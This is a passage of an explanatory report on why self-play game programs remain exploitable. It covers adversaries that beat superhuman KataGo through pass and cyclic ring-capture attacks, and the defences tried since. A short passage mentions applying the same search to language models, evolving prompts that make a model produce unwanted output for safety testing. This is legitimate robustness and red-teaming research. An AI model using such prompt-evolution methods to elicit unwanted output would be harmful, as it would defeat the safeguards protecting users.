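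AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league designed to supply those opponents. Its main agents trained against themselves and every earlier agent. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The exploiters searched for weaknesses as an outside attacker would, but while the developers could still address what they found.

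The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares these methods on the fighting game Street Fighter II, with separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. After training, it freezes the highest-rated agent from each method and trains a new exploiter against each one.

| How the agent trained | Training steps, left side (millions) | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
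|---|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Two agents, each against the other's latest version | 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League and PSRO training did lower exploitability compared with training against the built-in opponent, but exploiters still beat every agent easily. The league's left-side agent rated 600 points above the agent trained with the simple two-agent method, so it should win about 97 percent of games between them. Yet the exploiter's win rate against the league agent was only two points lower than against the simpler one, well within the variation between runs. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment.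 All the training ran on a single server with eight GPUs, so a much larger league might do better.

Results from competitive Pokémon are similar. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained an exploiter against its highest-rated agent in each of four settings. After 3 million steps, every exploiter won about 100 percent of its games. The best agent, which had learned by imitating human games and then training with fictitious play, had won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could still adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

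### Regret and regularisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation, a leading method for poker, learns from how much better each alternative would have done, rather than by training best responses. Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more and scissors 2 points more. These differences are the player's regrets. In the usual version of the method, the player next throws paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time, in proportion to the regrets. The method then repeats the calculation with the accumulated regrets, separately in every information set. As in fictitious play, the average strategy converges to an equilibrium, but usually faster.

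The basic method is hard to use on large games because it has to go through the whole game tree repeatedly. *Beyond Reasoning* cites earlier work on Dudo, a bluffing dice game, in which a single pass took about 4.5 days with seven dice and only one combination of rolls. Sampling parts of the tree is faster but gives noisy results, which neural networks have trouble learning from.

Regularisation instead tries to stop the latest strategy from cycling, so that nobody needs the average. One such method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new strategy π to make this quantity as large as possible:

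E<sub>π</sub>[*q*] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π<sub>*t*</sub>)

The first term is the average value of the moves π would choose. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term penalises π for moving away from a reference strategy ρ, often one that chooses moves at random. The third penalises it for moving too far from the current strategy π<sub>*t*</sub> in one step. The numbers α and η set how strong the penalties are.

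If an opponent throws too much rock, a player who simply makes the best response switches entirely to paper, and the opponent then gains by switching to scissors. A regularised player shifts only partly towards paper, so the opponent gains less from the next switch and the swings die down.

The penalty distorts the result in most games, because it constantly pulls play towards random moves, and random play usually isn't the equilibrium. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, handles this by changing the strategy that the penalty pulls towards. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that DeepNash modifies the game to include the penalty, solves the modified game, then uses that solution to modify the game again.

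While training Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues gradually weakened the penalties and shrank the updates. If they weakened the penalties too slowly, the program stayed weak. If they weakened them too fast, it improved quickly at first, but its play lost its randomness, it became less able to learn and it was often easy to exploit. Someone who saw only the early gains in playing strength would have chosen the schedule that was too fast.

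### Comparing the methods with exact exploitability

Most of these comparisons rely on trained exploiters, which may miss weaknesses. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* avoids this by measuring exploitability exactly in its five test games: liar's dice, and four hidden-move versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex. Each game has roughly 6 to 27 million information sets.

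The study compares four specialised methods with three general policy-gradient methods. The specialised methods are based on fictitious play, PSRO, regret minimisation and DeepNash's form of regularisation. The policy-gradient methods are magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG, which repeatedly make moves more likely if they led to better results than expected. PPO and PPG are standard tools for problems that needn't involve an opponent. The researchers tried 50 settings for each method in each game, running each setting three times, then ran the best five ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

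None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. The regret-based method did badly in every game. PSRO did badly in three games and in a fourth found an equilibrium only on some runs. The fictitious-play and DeepNash methods sometimes matched the general ones but usually did worse.

This doesn't vindicate the naive self-play of the rock-paper-scissors example, because all three general methods reward randomness and limit the size of each update, much as magnetic mirror descent does. The researchers suspect that earlier studies set the reward for randomness too low, at a level normal for training without an opponent, and then blamed the method. They also caution that four of the five games are alike, that each specialised family had only about one representative out of dozens of variants, and that training stopped at 10 million steps. Go may well behave differently, because it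 has no hidden information and the program searches before every move.

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify noise as another obstacle. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. At equilibrium both choose at random, so heads is worth exactly zero on average to the first player. But any single game returns +1 or −1, depending on the second player's choice. The usual way of assigning credit to a move passes this noise on to the learner, even if the network's estimates of position values are perfect. The noise persists in games with hidden information because good play stays random, whereas in tasks with no opponent it mostly fades as the program settles on its best moves.

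The remedy is to average over the possible later moves instead of using the one that occurred. In matching pennies that gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the correct value. In three of the games with exact measurements, this lowered exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with well-tuned alternatives and took about 5 percent more computation. The alternatives were evidently still exploitable, even in games small enough to measure exactly. So some of the weakness left by self-play comes from inefficient learning, which researchers can fix without changing the opponents.

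### More training, and the newest programs

More self-play can make a program harder to exploit. The exploiters' winnings against Solly, the liar's poker agent in *Beyond Reasoning*, fell from about 1 unit a round to 0.25 as it trained beyond its first 10,000 steps. In these three-player games, winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round. A larger exploiter did no better, so the winnings probably didn't fall because the original exploiters were too small. In the 7,000-run comparison, preliminary tests also suggested that every method's exploitability was still falling at 10 million steps.

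In both cases, exploitability fell but had not reached zero by the time training ended. In a two-player version of liar's poker, Solly won 48 percent of 100 hands against elite human players and 44 percent of 1,000 hands against a trained exploiter. Only the second result is clearly a losing one. The KataGo network with an exploitability of at least 0.946 had trained for far longer than Solly, so the amount of training alone is a poor guide to how exploitable a program is.

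There is little direct evidence about the newest superhuman programs, which play Stratego, Generals.io and Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. The main evaluations of the Stratego and Generals.io programs were matches against people and other programs, and did not include an opponent trained to exploit them.

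Opponents in such matches vary a lot in how hard they look for weaknesses. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022 and reached the site's top three. A former world champion, quoted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected it to do very well at the World Championship. At a demonstration there in 2023, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it. Sokota and colleagues point out that the website's players were well below the top level. Those players also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for flaws in it or to try the same trick twice.

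Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, played 20 games against the Stratego AI Ataraxos over three weeks, with a bonus for each win. He knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. This is decent evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness that an expert can find quickly, but an automated exploiter can play millions of games and might find one that he missed.

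The Generals.io program came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder, and beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. Straka and colleagues trained it only against its own latest version, the form of self-play with the weakest guarantees, so testing it against a program trained to exploit its weaknesses would be especially informative. The test should need fairly little compute, since their training run took seven days on four GPUs, and they have released the code and a simulator that can play more than 40 million turns a second on one GPU.

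Researchers' tools don't encourage such tests. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) provides fast versions of ten games of hidden information for training and comparing programs. It measures performance by exploitability in two miniature forms of poker, and by win rates or chips won in the other eight games.

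## How a weak player was trained to beat superhuman Go programs

The attack on KataGo builds on an earlier one against simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained adversaries for several two-player games between humanoid figures in a physics simulator. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner, trained through self-play, lost 47 percent of its games to a normal blocker and 86 percent to the adversary. The adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

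To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its information about the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner's losses to the normal blocker rose to 78 percent, but it won 99 percent of its games against the adversary. The adversary, which did nothing to block the way, had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins.

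Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3 percent as many steps of simulated play as training the victims. When the researchers retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 percent to about 10 percent. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

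But Tseng and colleagues note that these victims performed below human level, which left open whether they were vulnerable simply because they were weak. A robot that falls over when it sees an odd posture may just be bad at running. KataGo was a way to test this because it plays Go at a superhuman level.

### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker gray-box access to KataGo, meaning the attacker could query the network but not read its parameters. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has this much access, even if the program's maker keeps its inner workings secret.

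The adversary is trained by victim-play, which adapts KataGo's own training method. It plays against a frozen victim, as the exploiter of Timbers and colleagues did, and learns only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would partly train it to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

Like that exploiter, the adversary uses the victim's own network to predict the victim's replies during its search. Suppose a move would threaten a large group of KataGo's stones. A good player would defend the group, so a search that assumed good play would discard the move. But if KataGo's network gives a 95 percent probability to playing somewhere else, the adversary's search mostly follows that continuation and finds the capture.

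This method predicts what KataGo would play if it didn't search ahead. An exact prediction would have to repeat KataGo's full search for every reply the adversary considers, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues tried exact prediction in some tests, but trained their main adversaries with the faster method.

The adversary starts from random parameters, but it can still learn from games it loses because KataGo's training system also has the network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board at the end. The researchers also used a curriculum, which for their more powerful attack had 28 stages and began with an early, weak KataGo network that played without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. Once it reached the final network, the researchers raised the threshold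 to 75 percent and increased the victim's search in stages, from 2 visits to 131,072.

The adversary's network is small. One evaluation takes about a forty-eighth of the arithmetic that KataGo's final network needs.

### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

A Go player with no useful move left may pass, and the game ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting the score. Programs can't negotiate, so Wang and colleagues used a standard set of computer rules, under which a doomed stone generally stays on the board unless the opponent has captured it. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it.

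The first trained adversary walls off one corner and scatters a few weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo could capture those stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets the whole corner because only its stones border it. KataGo gets none of the empty space elsewhere, because the stones it failed to capture also border that space.

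This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of the researchers' estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 percent and its predicted winning margin averaged 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

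KataGo lost these games under the computer rules it had trained on, although a Go player might not count them as real defeats because KataGo would have won under human scoring. KataGo also receives the rules in force as part of its input, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play. The more serious limitation is that a little search is enough to stop the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

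A hand-written patch also stopped the adversary. The researchers forbade KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside territory it held securely, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength in ordinary games, but it created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both should leave it alone. The patched program sometimes had to make that losing move because it couldn't pass. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions and beat the patched program consistently, though it lost to the unpatched one.

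### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then ran their method again from random parameters against the patched KataGo. This produced the cyclic attack, which also works against the unpatched program and achieved the 97.3 percent win rate.

The attack relies on the basic rule of capture. Connected stones form a group, and a group stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. The opponent captures the whole group by filling the last empty point.

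A Go expert on the team described a typical game. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. From about move 74 the adversary slowly builds a wall around the outside, so that the ring lies between the small group and the wall. KataGo has over 100 moves to respond. Until move 189 it can still save the ring and win by a huge margin with a move that someone who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring.

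The adversary gives up most of the board to set this up, so it wins or loses by wide margins. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, has eight sample games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

About 40 percent of the way through training, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were usually not rings. Those traps took effect within a move or two, and KataGo at 4,096 visits almost always detected them in advance. About halfway through training, the adversary switched to capturing mostly rings. It began winning consistently against KataGo with search only near the end, after it had learned to induce KataGo's decisive mistake several moves before the capture.

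### How much search helps

The table gives the final adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. With 50 games, a result of 72 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 84 percent. To save time, the researchers also split KataGo's search across many parallel threads, which tends to weaken its play at a given number of visits. Still, KataGo lost most of the games with 10 million visits per move, a search that would take a powerful home computer more than an hour each move.

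More search does help in individual positions. The team's expert reviewed ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of these ten positions.

The final adversary had trained against deeper searches, and its traps were harder to detect. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in games against weaker search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits for each, but it chose a losing move in all five.

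The adversary's mistakes also lowered its win rate. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, and in five of those it blundered after reaching a position where correct play would have guaranteed a win. The researchers replayed these five positions with the more compute-intensive search, which simulates KataGo looking ahead, and the adversary found the right move in every one. In two of them, simulating just 10 visits was enough. A better attacker with the same basic strategy would therefore probably win more than 82 percent of these games.

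### What KataGo got wrong

In games it loses, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less confident and change much more slowly. This helps explain why search is a poor remedy. Search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it scores a line of play as a win for KataGo even when the line ends with the ring surrounded but not yet captured.

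David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested a reason for the misjudgement. To tell whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from neighbouring points along the whole group. In a ring, that information can travel back to where it started. If the network can't detect that it has already counted an empty point, it will count it repeatedly and overestimate how much room the group has.

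Wang and colleagues looked for traces of this inside the network, which processes the board in about 40 layers. Each layer in the part they examined has 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with the ring intact and the other with it broken by changing or moving one or two stones. The change did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, so a network that evaluated positions accurately should have treated both versions alike.

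At layer 25, the numbers for the two positions were fairly similar, but at layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version trained on ring positions. They didn't stand out when the ring was already broken in both positions of a pair.

This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings. It doesn't confirm Wu's explanation, because it shows where the network's processing diverges but not which calculation goes wrong. The researchers examined only a few positions, and they caution that the problem may start in an earlier layer.

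### People and other programs

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 as white. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a novice's rank. These games slightly understate its ability, because it predicted that people would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary had trouble even with other versions of KataGo. The pass adversary, for example, got worse at beating an older, weaker KataGo network as it specialised against the newest one.

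The cyclic adversary also beat other superhuman programs, but rarely. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent), far below its 97 percent win rate against KataGo. Five wins against ELF OpenGo are still remarkable for a novice-level player, since an earlier version of that program had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and both programs kept making moves it had not predicted.

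A person could transfer the attack much better. The team's Go expert learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then played it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games (93 percent) against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo set up by someone else, though with so few games his true win rate could plausibly be 70 percent. He won again after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

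Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, and Tseng and colleagues report that Golaxy is also vulnerable. So the low transfer rates seem to reflect the adversary's narrow training more than any resistance in the other programs, since a person who understands the attack can adjust when the opponent does something unexpected. Keeping a program private therefore offers limited protection, because an attacker can find a weakness in a public program and try it on the private one.

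### Was the attack cheap?

Wang and colleagues estimated that the cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days of compute, or 14 percent of the at least 15,881 GPU-days used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later used the same figure for the attack but put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to about a tenth.

The lower number was always meant as a minimum. The later part of KataGo's training ran on volunteers' computers, and nobody had a full record of the compute they used. The first 1.23 billion rows of training data took a documented 6,730 GPU-days, and Wang and colleagues scaled this up to the final 2.90 billion rows by assuming that every row took the same amount of compute. The later rows probably took more, because they came from larger networks that searched more.

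The table shows how the cost rises with the win rate. The cyclic results are against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and the pass result is against unpatched KataGo without search.

| Attack | GPU-days | Share of 15,881 | Share of 21,681 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20.4 | 0.13% | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| Cyclic, early version | 750 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| Cyclic, intermediate version | 1,206 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 94% |
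| Cyclic, final version | 2,223 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 95.7% |

The last thousand GPU-days added very little for an attacker who only needs to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. They were used to train against much deeper searches. In the later stages, most of the attacker's compute was used to run the victim's search, which is why the attack used more than a tenth of KataGo's compute but less than 2 percent as many training games. A victim that searches more therefore takes more compute to train against, even if it isn't much harder to beat.

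Finding the cyclic attack was difficult by most standards, even though it took little compute compared with the enormous amount used to train KataGo. Its 2,223 GPU-days would take about six years on a single GPU of the kind used as the yardstick, whereas the humanoid adversaries took one working day on an ordinary processor. The total also covers only the run that succeeded, and leaves out earlier experiments and the researchers' time. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

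Once the researchers had published their games, a competent player could learn the attack and repeat it without any computing power. When people can understand and reproduce a weakness, the compute used to find it is a poor guide to how well protected the victim is afterwards.

These percentages also don't show whether attacking takes less compute than defending. They compare the compute used for the attack with all the compute KataGo's developers and volunteers used to make it good at Go, almost none of which went towards resisting an adversary. The only defence the researchers had to overcome was a patch they had added themselves. A fair comparison needs a victim whose developers have put a lot of compute into stopping this kind of attack.

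### Weaknesses in a football program

Go programs could be unusually fragile, so evidence from other games matters. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) examined TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier programs by a wide margin.

Their method, MADRID, doesn't train an opponent. It searches for starting positions from which TiZero does worse than some other program would. The other programs are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. For each starting position θ, MADRID estimates TiZero's regret:

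regret(θ) = *V*<sub>θ</sub>(other program, TiZero) − *V*<sub>θ</sub>(TiZero, TiZero)

*V*<sub>θ</sub> is the first-named side's average result when play starts from θ. The result is +1 if that side scores the next goal, −1 if it concedes the next goal and 0 if neither side scores within a short period. If an old version of TiZero scores from a position where the current version fails to, the regret is 1.

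MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells. It stores the highest-regret position found so far for each comparison program and each cell the ball can be in. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and keeps the new version if its regret is higher. A run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days on one GPU.

From random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the programs it was compared with, but in about 90 percent of the positions that MADRID found, a supposedly weaker program did better. TiZero sometimes shot into its own goal and often passed to teammates who were clearly offside. Its defenders had trouble with opponents who walked with the ball, perhaps because TiZero's own players always sprint.

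This is weaker evidence than a lost match, because an opponent can't choose where all 20 outfield players stand, and some of these positions may never come up in a real game. The 90 percent figure may also be too high, because MADRID measured each regret over only four repetitions of a game that involves a lot of chance, then kept the highest values. Wang and colleagues built a comparable Go position by hand. Black can always win from it by following a simple rule, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40 percent of the time. Such a position reveals a blind spot, but it doesn't show that an opponent could bring the position about.

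The walking opponents are the exception, since any opponent can choose to walk. Training an adversary against TiZero in full matches could test whether walking is enough to win.

The same kind of search works on language models. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) replaced the football positions with prompts and evolved a collection of them to find varied ways of making a model produce unwanted output. The method helped test and improve the safety of several models, including Meta's Llama 3 models.

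## What happened when Go programs were defended

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training the program to resist the cyclic attack in December 2022, after the researchers told him about it. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the resulting networks, then built two defences of their own and attacked those too. Every attack was adaptive, and the adversaries had the same gray-box access and 600 visits per move as before.

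There were good reasons to expect a defence to work. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work for general readers, points out that nobody had designed KataGo with such attacks in mind, so a simple remedy might have been enough. People can also stop the attack easily by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. An amateur can do this almost every time.

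### Training on hand-made positions

Self-play rarely produces rings of this kind, so Wu now has KataGo start some of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack instead of from an empty board. KataGo plays both sides from there and learns from the result. These games made up 0.08 percent of the total at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other versions of the attack.

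KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, this time against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it won 47 percent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then tested the December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much of the new training. Another retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings by training a separate adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to capture rings. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits with a new method, which they call the gift attack.

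In this attack, KataGo makes a pointless move that a human player would avoid, which lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo could capture a stone straight back, but the adversary arranges the board so that recapturing would repeat an earlier position. Go's superko rule forbids this because games could otherwise go on forever. While KataGo is unable to recapture, the adversary brings a dead group back to life.

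KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input, but Wu found that its predictions for these positions stay the same when the rule changes. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, he suggests that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero, measured over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. The researchers then trained another cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary, which builds a larger, more oblong ring, won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

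### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Hand-made positions can only cover attacks that somebody has already found, so Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new attacks. They started with the undefended KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During KataGo's training, 18 percent of its games were against the frozen adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength.

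KataGo quickly learned to defend against each new adversary, and at 256 visits it soon won more than 95 percent of games against the current one. It also kept beating adversaries from earlier rounds, so it avoided the cycling that affects simple self-play in rock-paper-scissors, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. But it rarely won 100 percent of games, even though these adversaries play very poor Go, and it remained vulnerable at very low visits.

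After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary one last time. It won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, still by capturing rings. The adversary's own group inside the ring varied most from round to round, shrinking from very large in round two to a small diamond by round nine. The same human defence works against all of these versions.

The last adversary had built on eight rounds of earlier attacks, so the researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary. They named it after atari, the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state while KataGo builds a long, loosely connected ring. When the adversary threatens to cut a connection, KataGo fills the gap,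 which leaves the ring with only one empty point, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of the stones in atari. The atari adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. The other new adversary, which started from the finished original and tends to pass for its first few moves, won 91 percent at the same setting.

The training also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. When both networks used 4,096 visits per move, the defended one was rated 107 Elo points below the undefended one and lost 66 percent of games to it. The undefended network had taken 77 percent as much compute to train as the defended one. The last adversary beat the defended network less often, in 59 percent of games, but it needed only 600 visits per move and its network had one million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million. An amateur could have stopped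 its attack.

### Changing the network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack use convolutional networks, or very probably do. In these networks, each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about one side of a large ring has to travel step by step to reach the other. This fits Wu's suggestion that the network counts a ring's empty points more than once. A vision transformer, a design from image recognition, divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from any of them, however far apart.

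Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely through self-play. At 32,768 visits its estimated rating was 3,863, just below 3,877, the highest any human had reached at the time. At 65,536 visits it was 3,974. The transformer won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening that had also caused problems for early versions of KataGo. Adding positions from that opening to KataGo's training had fixed the problem, so hand-made positions can repair a weakness if it is narrow enough.

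The original cyclic adversary, which had never played the transformer-based program, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent of games, even with the transformer playing at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and persisted. As the transformer got better at Go, it lost more often to the original adversary, and so did a small convolutional network trained in the same way for comparison.

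The researchers also built a position by hand on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning. The transformer, at 512 visits, gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7 percent, which is about right. A 16-layer network shouldn't have trouble processing a board this small, so the error probably concerns rings specifically. Replacing the convolutional design therefore isn't enough to remove the weakness, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be enough. They suspect the cause is self-play training, or possibly deep learning in general.

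A hybrid of the two designs has done better, though on an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues describe ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained a ten-block hybrid and a ten-block convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The hybrid lost 23.9 percent of these games, compared with 70.4 percent for the convolutional network. It also did better in ordinary games against several older KataGo networks.

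Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid, so their result shows only that it resists one fixed attack. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until researchers trained an adversary against it. It then lost 78 percent of its games, up from 2.5 percent, even though it was searching 128 times as many positions per move as before.

### How much the defences helped

The table gives the results for the undefended network and each defended program. All the adversaries used 600 visits.

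| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, undefended | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
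| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final iterated | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final iterated | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Passing | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Passing | 4,096 | 5% |
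| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The undefended network lost 72 percent of its games even at 10 million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56 percent at 65,536 visits, less than a hundredth of the search. The December 2023 network also seems to have left cyclic adversaries with fewer ways to attack. The adversary trained against it builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more.

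Search helps a defended program much more against the gift attack than against cyclic attacks. Wu explains that the gift attack depends on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a modest search finds the problem. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. The project's Go expert tried both kinds of attack by hand. He managed the gift attack when KataGo used one visit per move, meaning it examined a single position, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. Using the big cyclic method, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

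The most encouraging result is that the atari adversary's win rate fell from 81 percent when its victim used 512 visits to 4 percent when the victim used 4,096. Its wins at 512 didn't come from searching slightly more than its victim, since the gift, atari and passing adversaries all won at least 55 percent of their games against 512-visit victims even when cut to 64 visits themselves. A victim at 512 visits is also well above the superhuman threshold. But an operator willing to pay for eight times as much search would have stopped nearly all of the atari adversary's wins, whereas the same increase would not have done so for undefended KataGo against the original adversary.

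The 4 percent could mean that the victim was robust or that the adversary needed more training. The adversary had stopped improving by the end of its run, and so had the passing adversary, which suggests that the defence had made strong attacks harder to find. But the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits. And the final iterated adversary won 42 percent of games against the nine-round victim at 65,536 visits, although the victim had used at most 512 during that adversary's training. So this victim still has weaknesses that deep search doesn't fix, though neither of the adversaries trained without the intermediate versions found one.

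### What the attacks and repairs cost

Tseng and colleagues calculated that training the adversaries took between 5 and 26 percent as much compute as training the defended KataGo networks they attacked. Each adversary's total includes the compute used to train the earlier adversary it started from. The next table lists the further training each attack needed separately.

| Adversary | Further training (GPU-days) | Total (GPU-days) | Further training ÷ victim's total | Total ÷ victim's total |
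|---|---|---|---|---|
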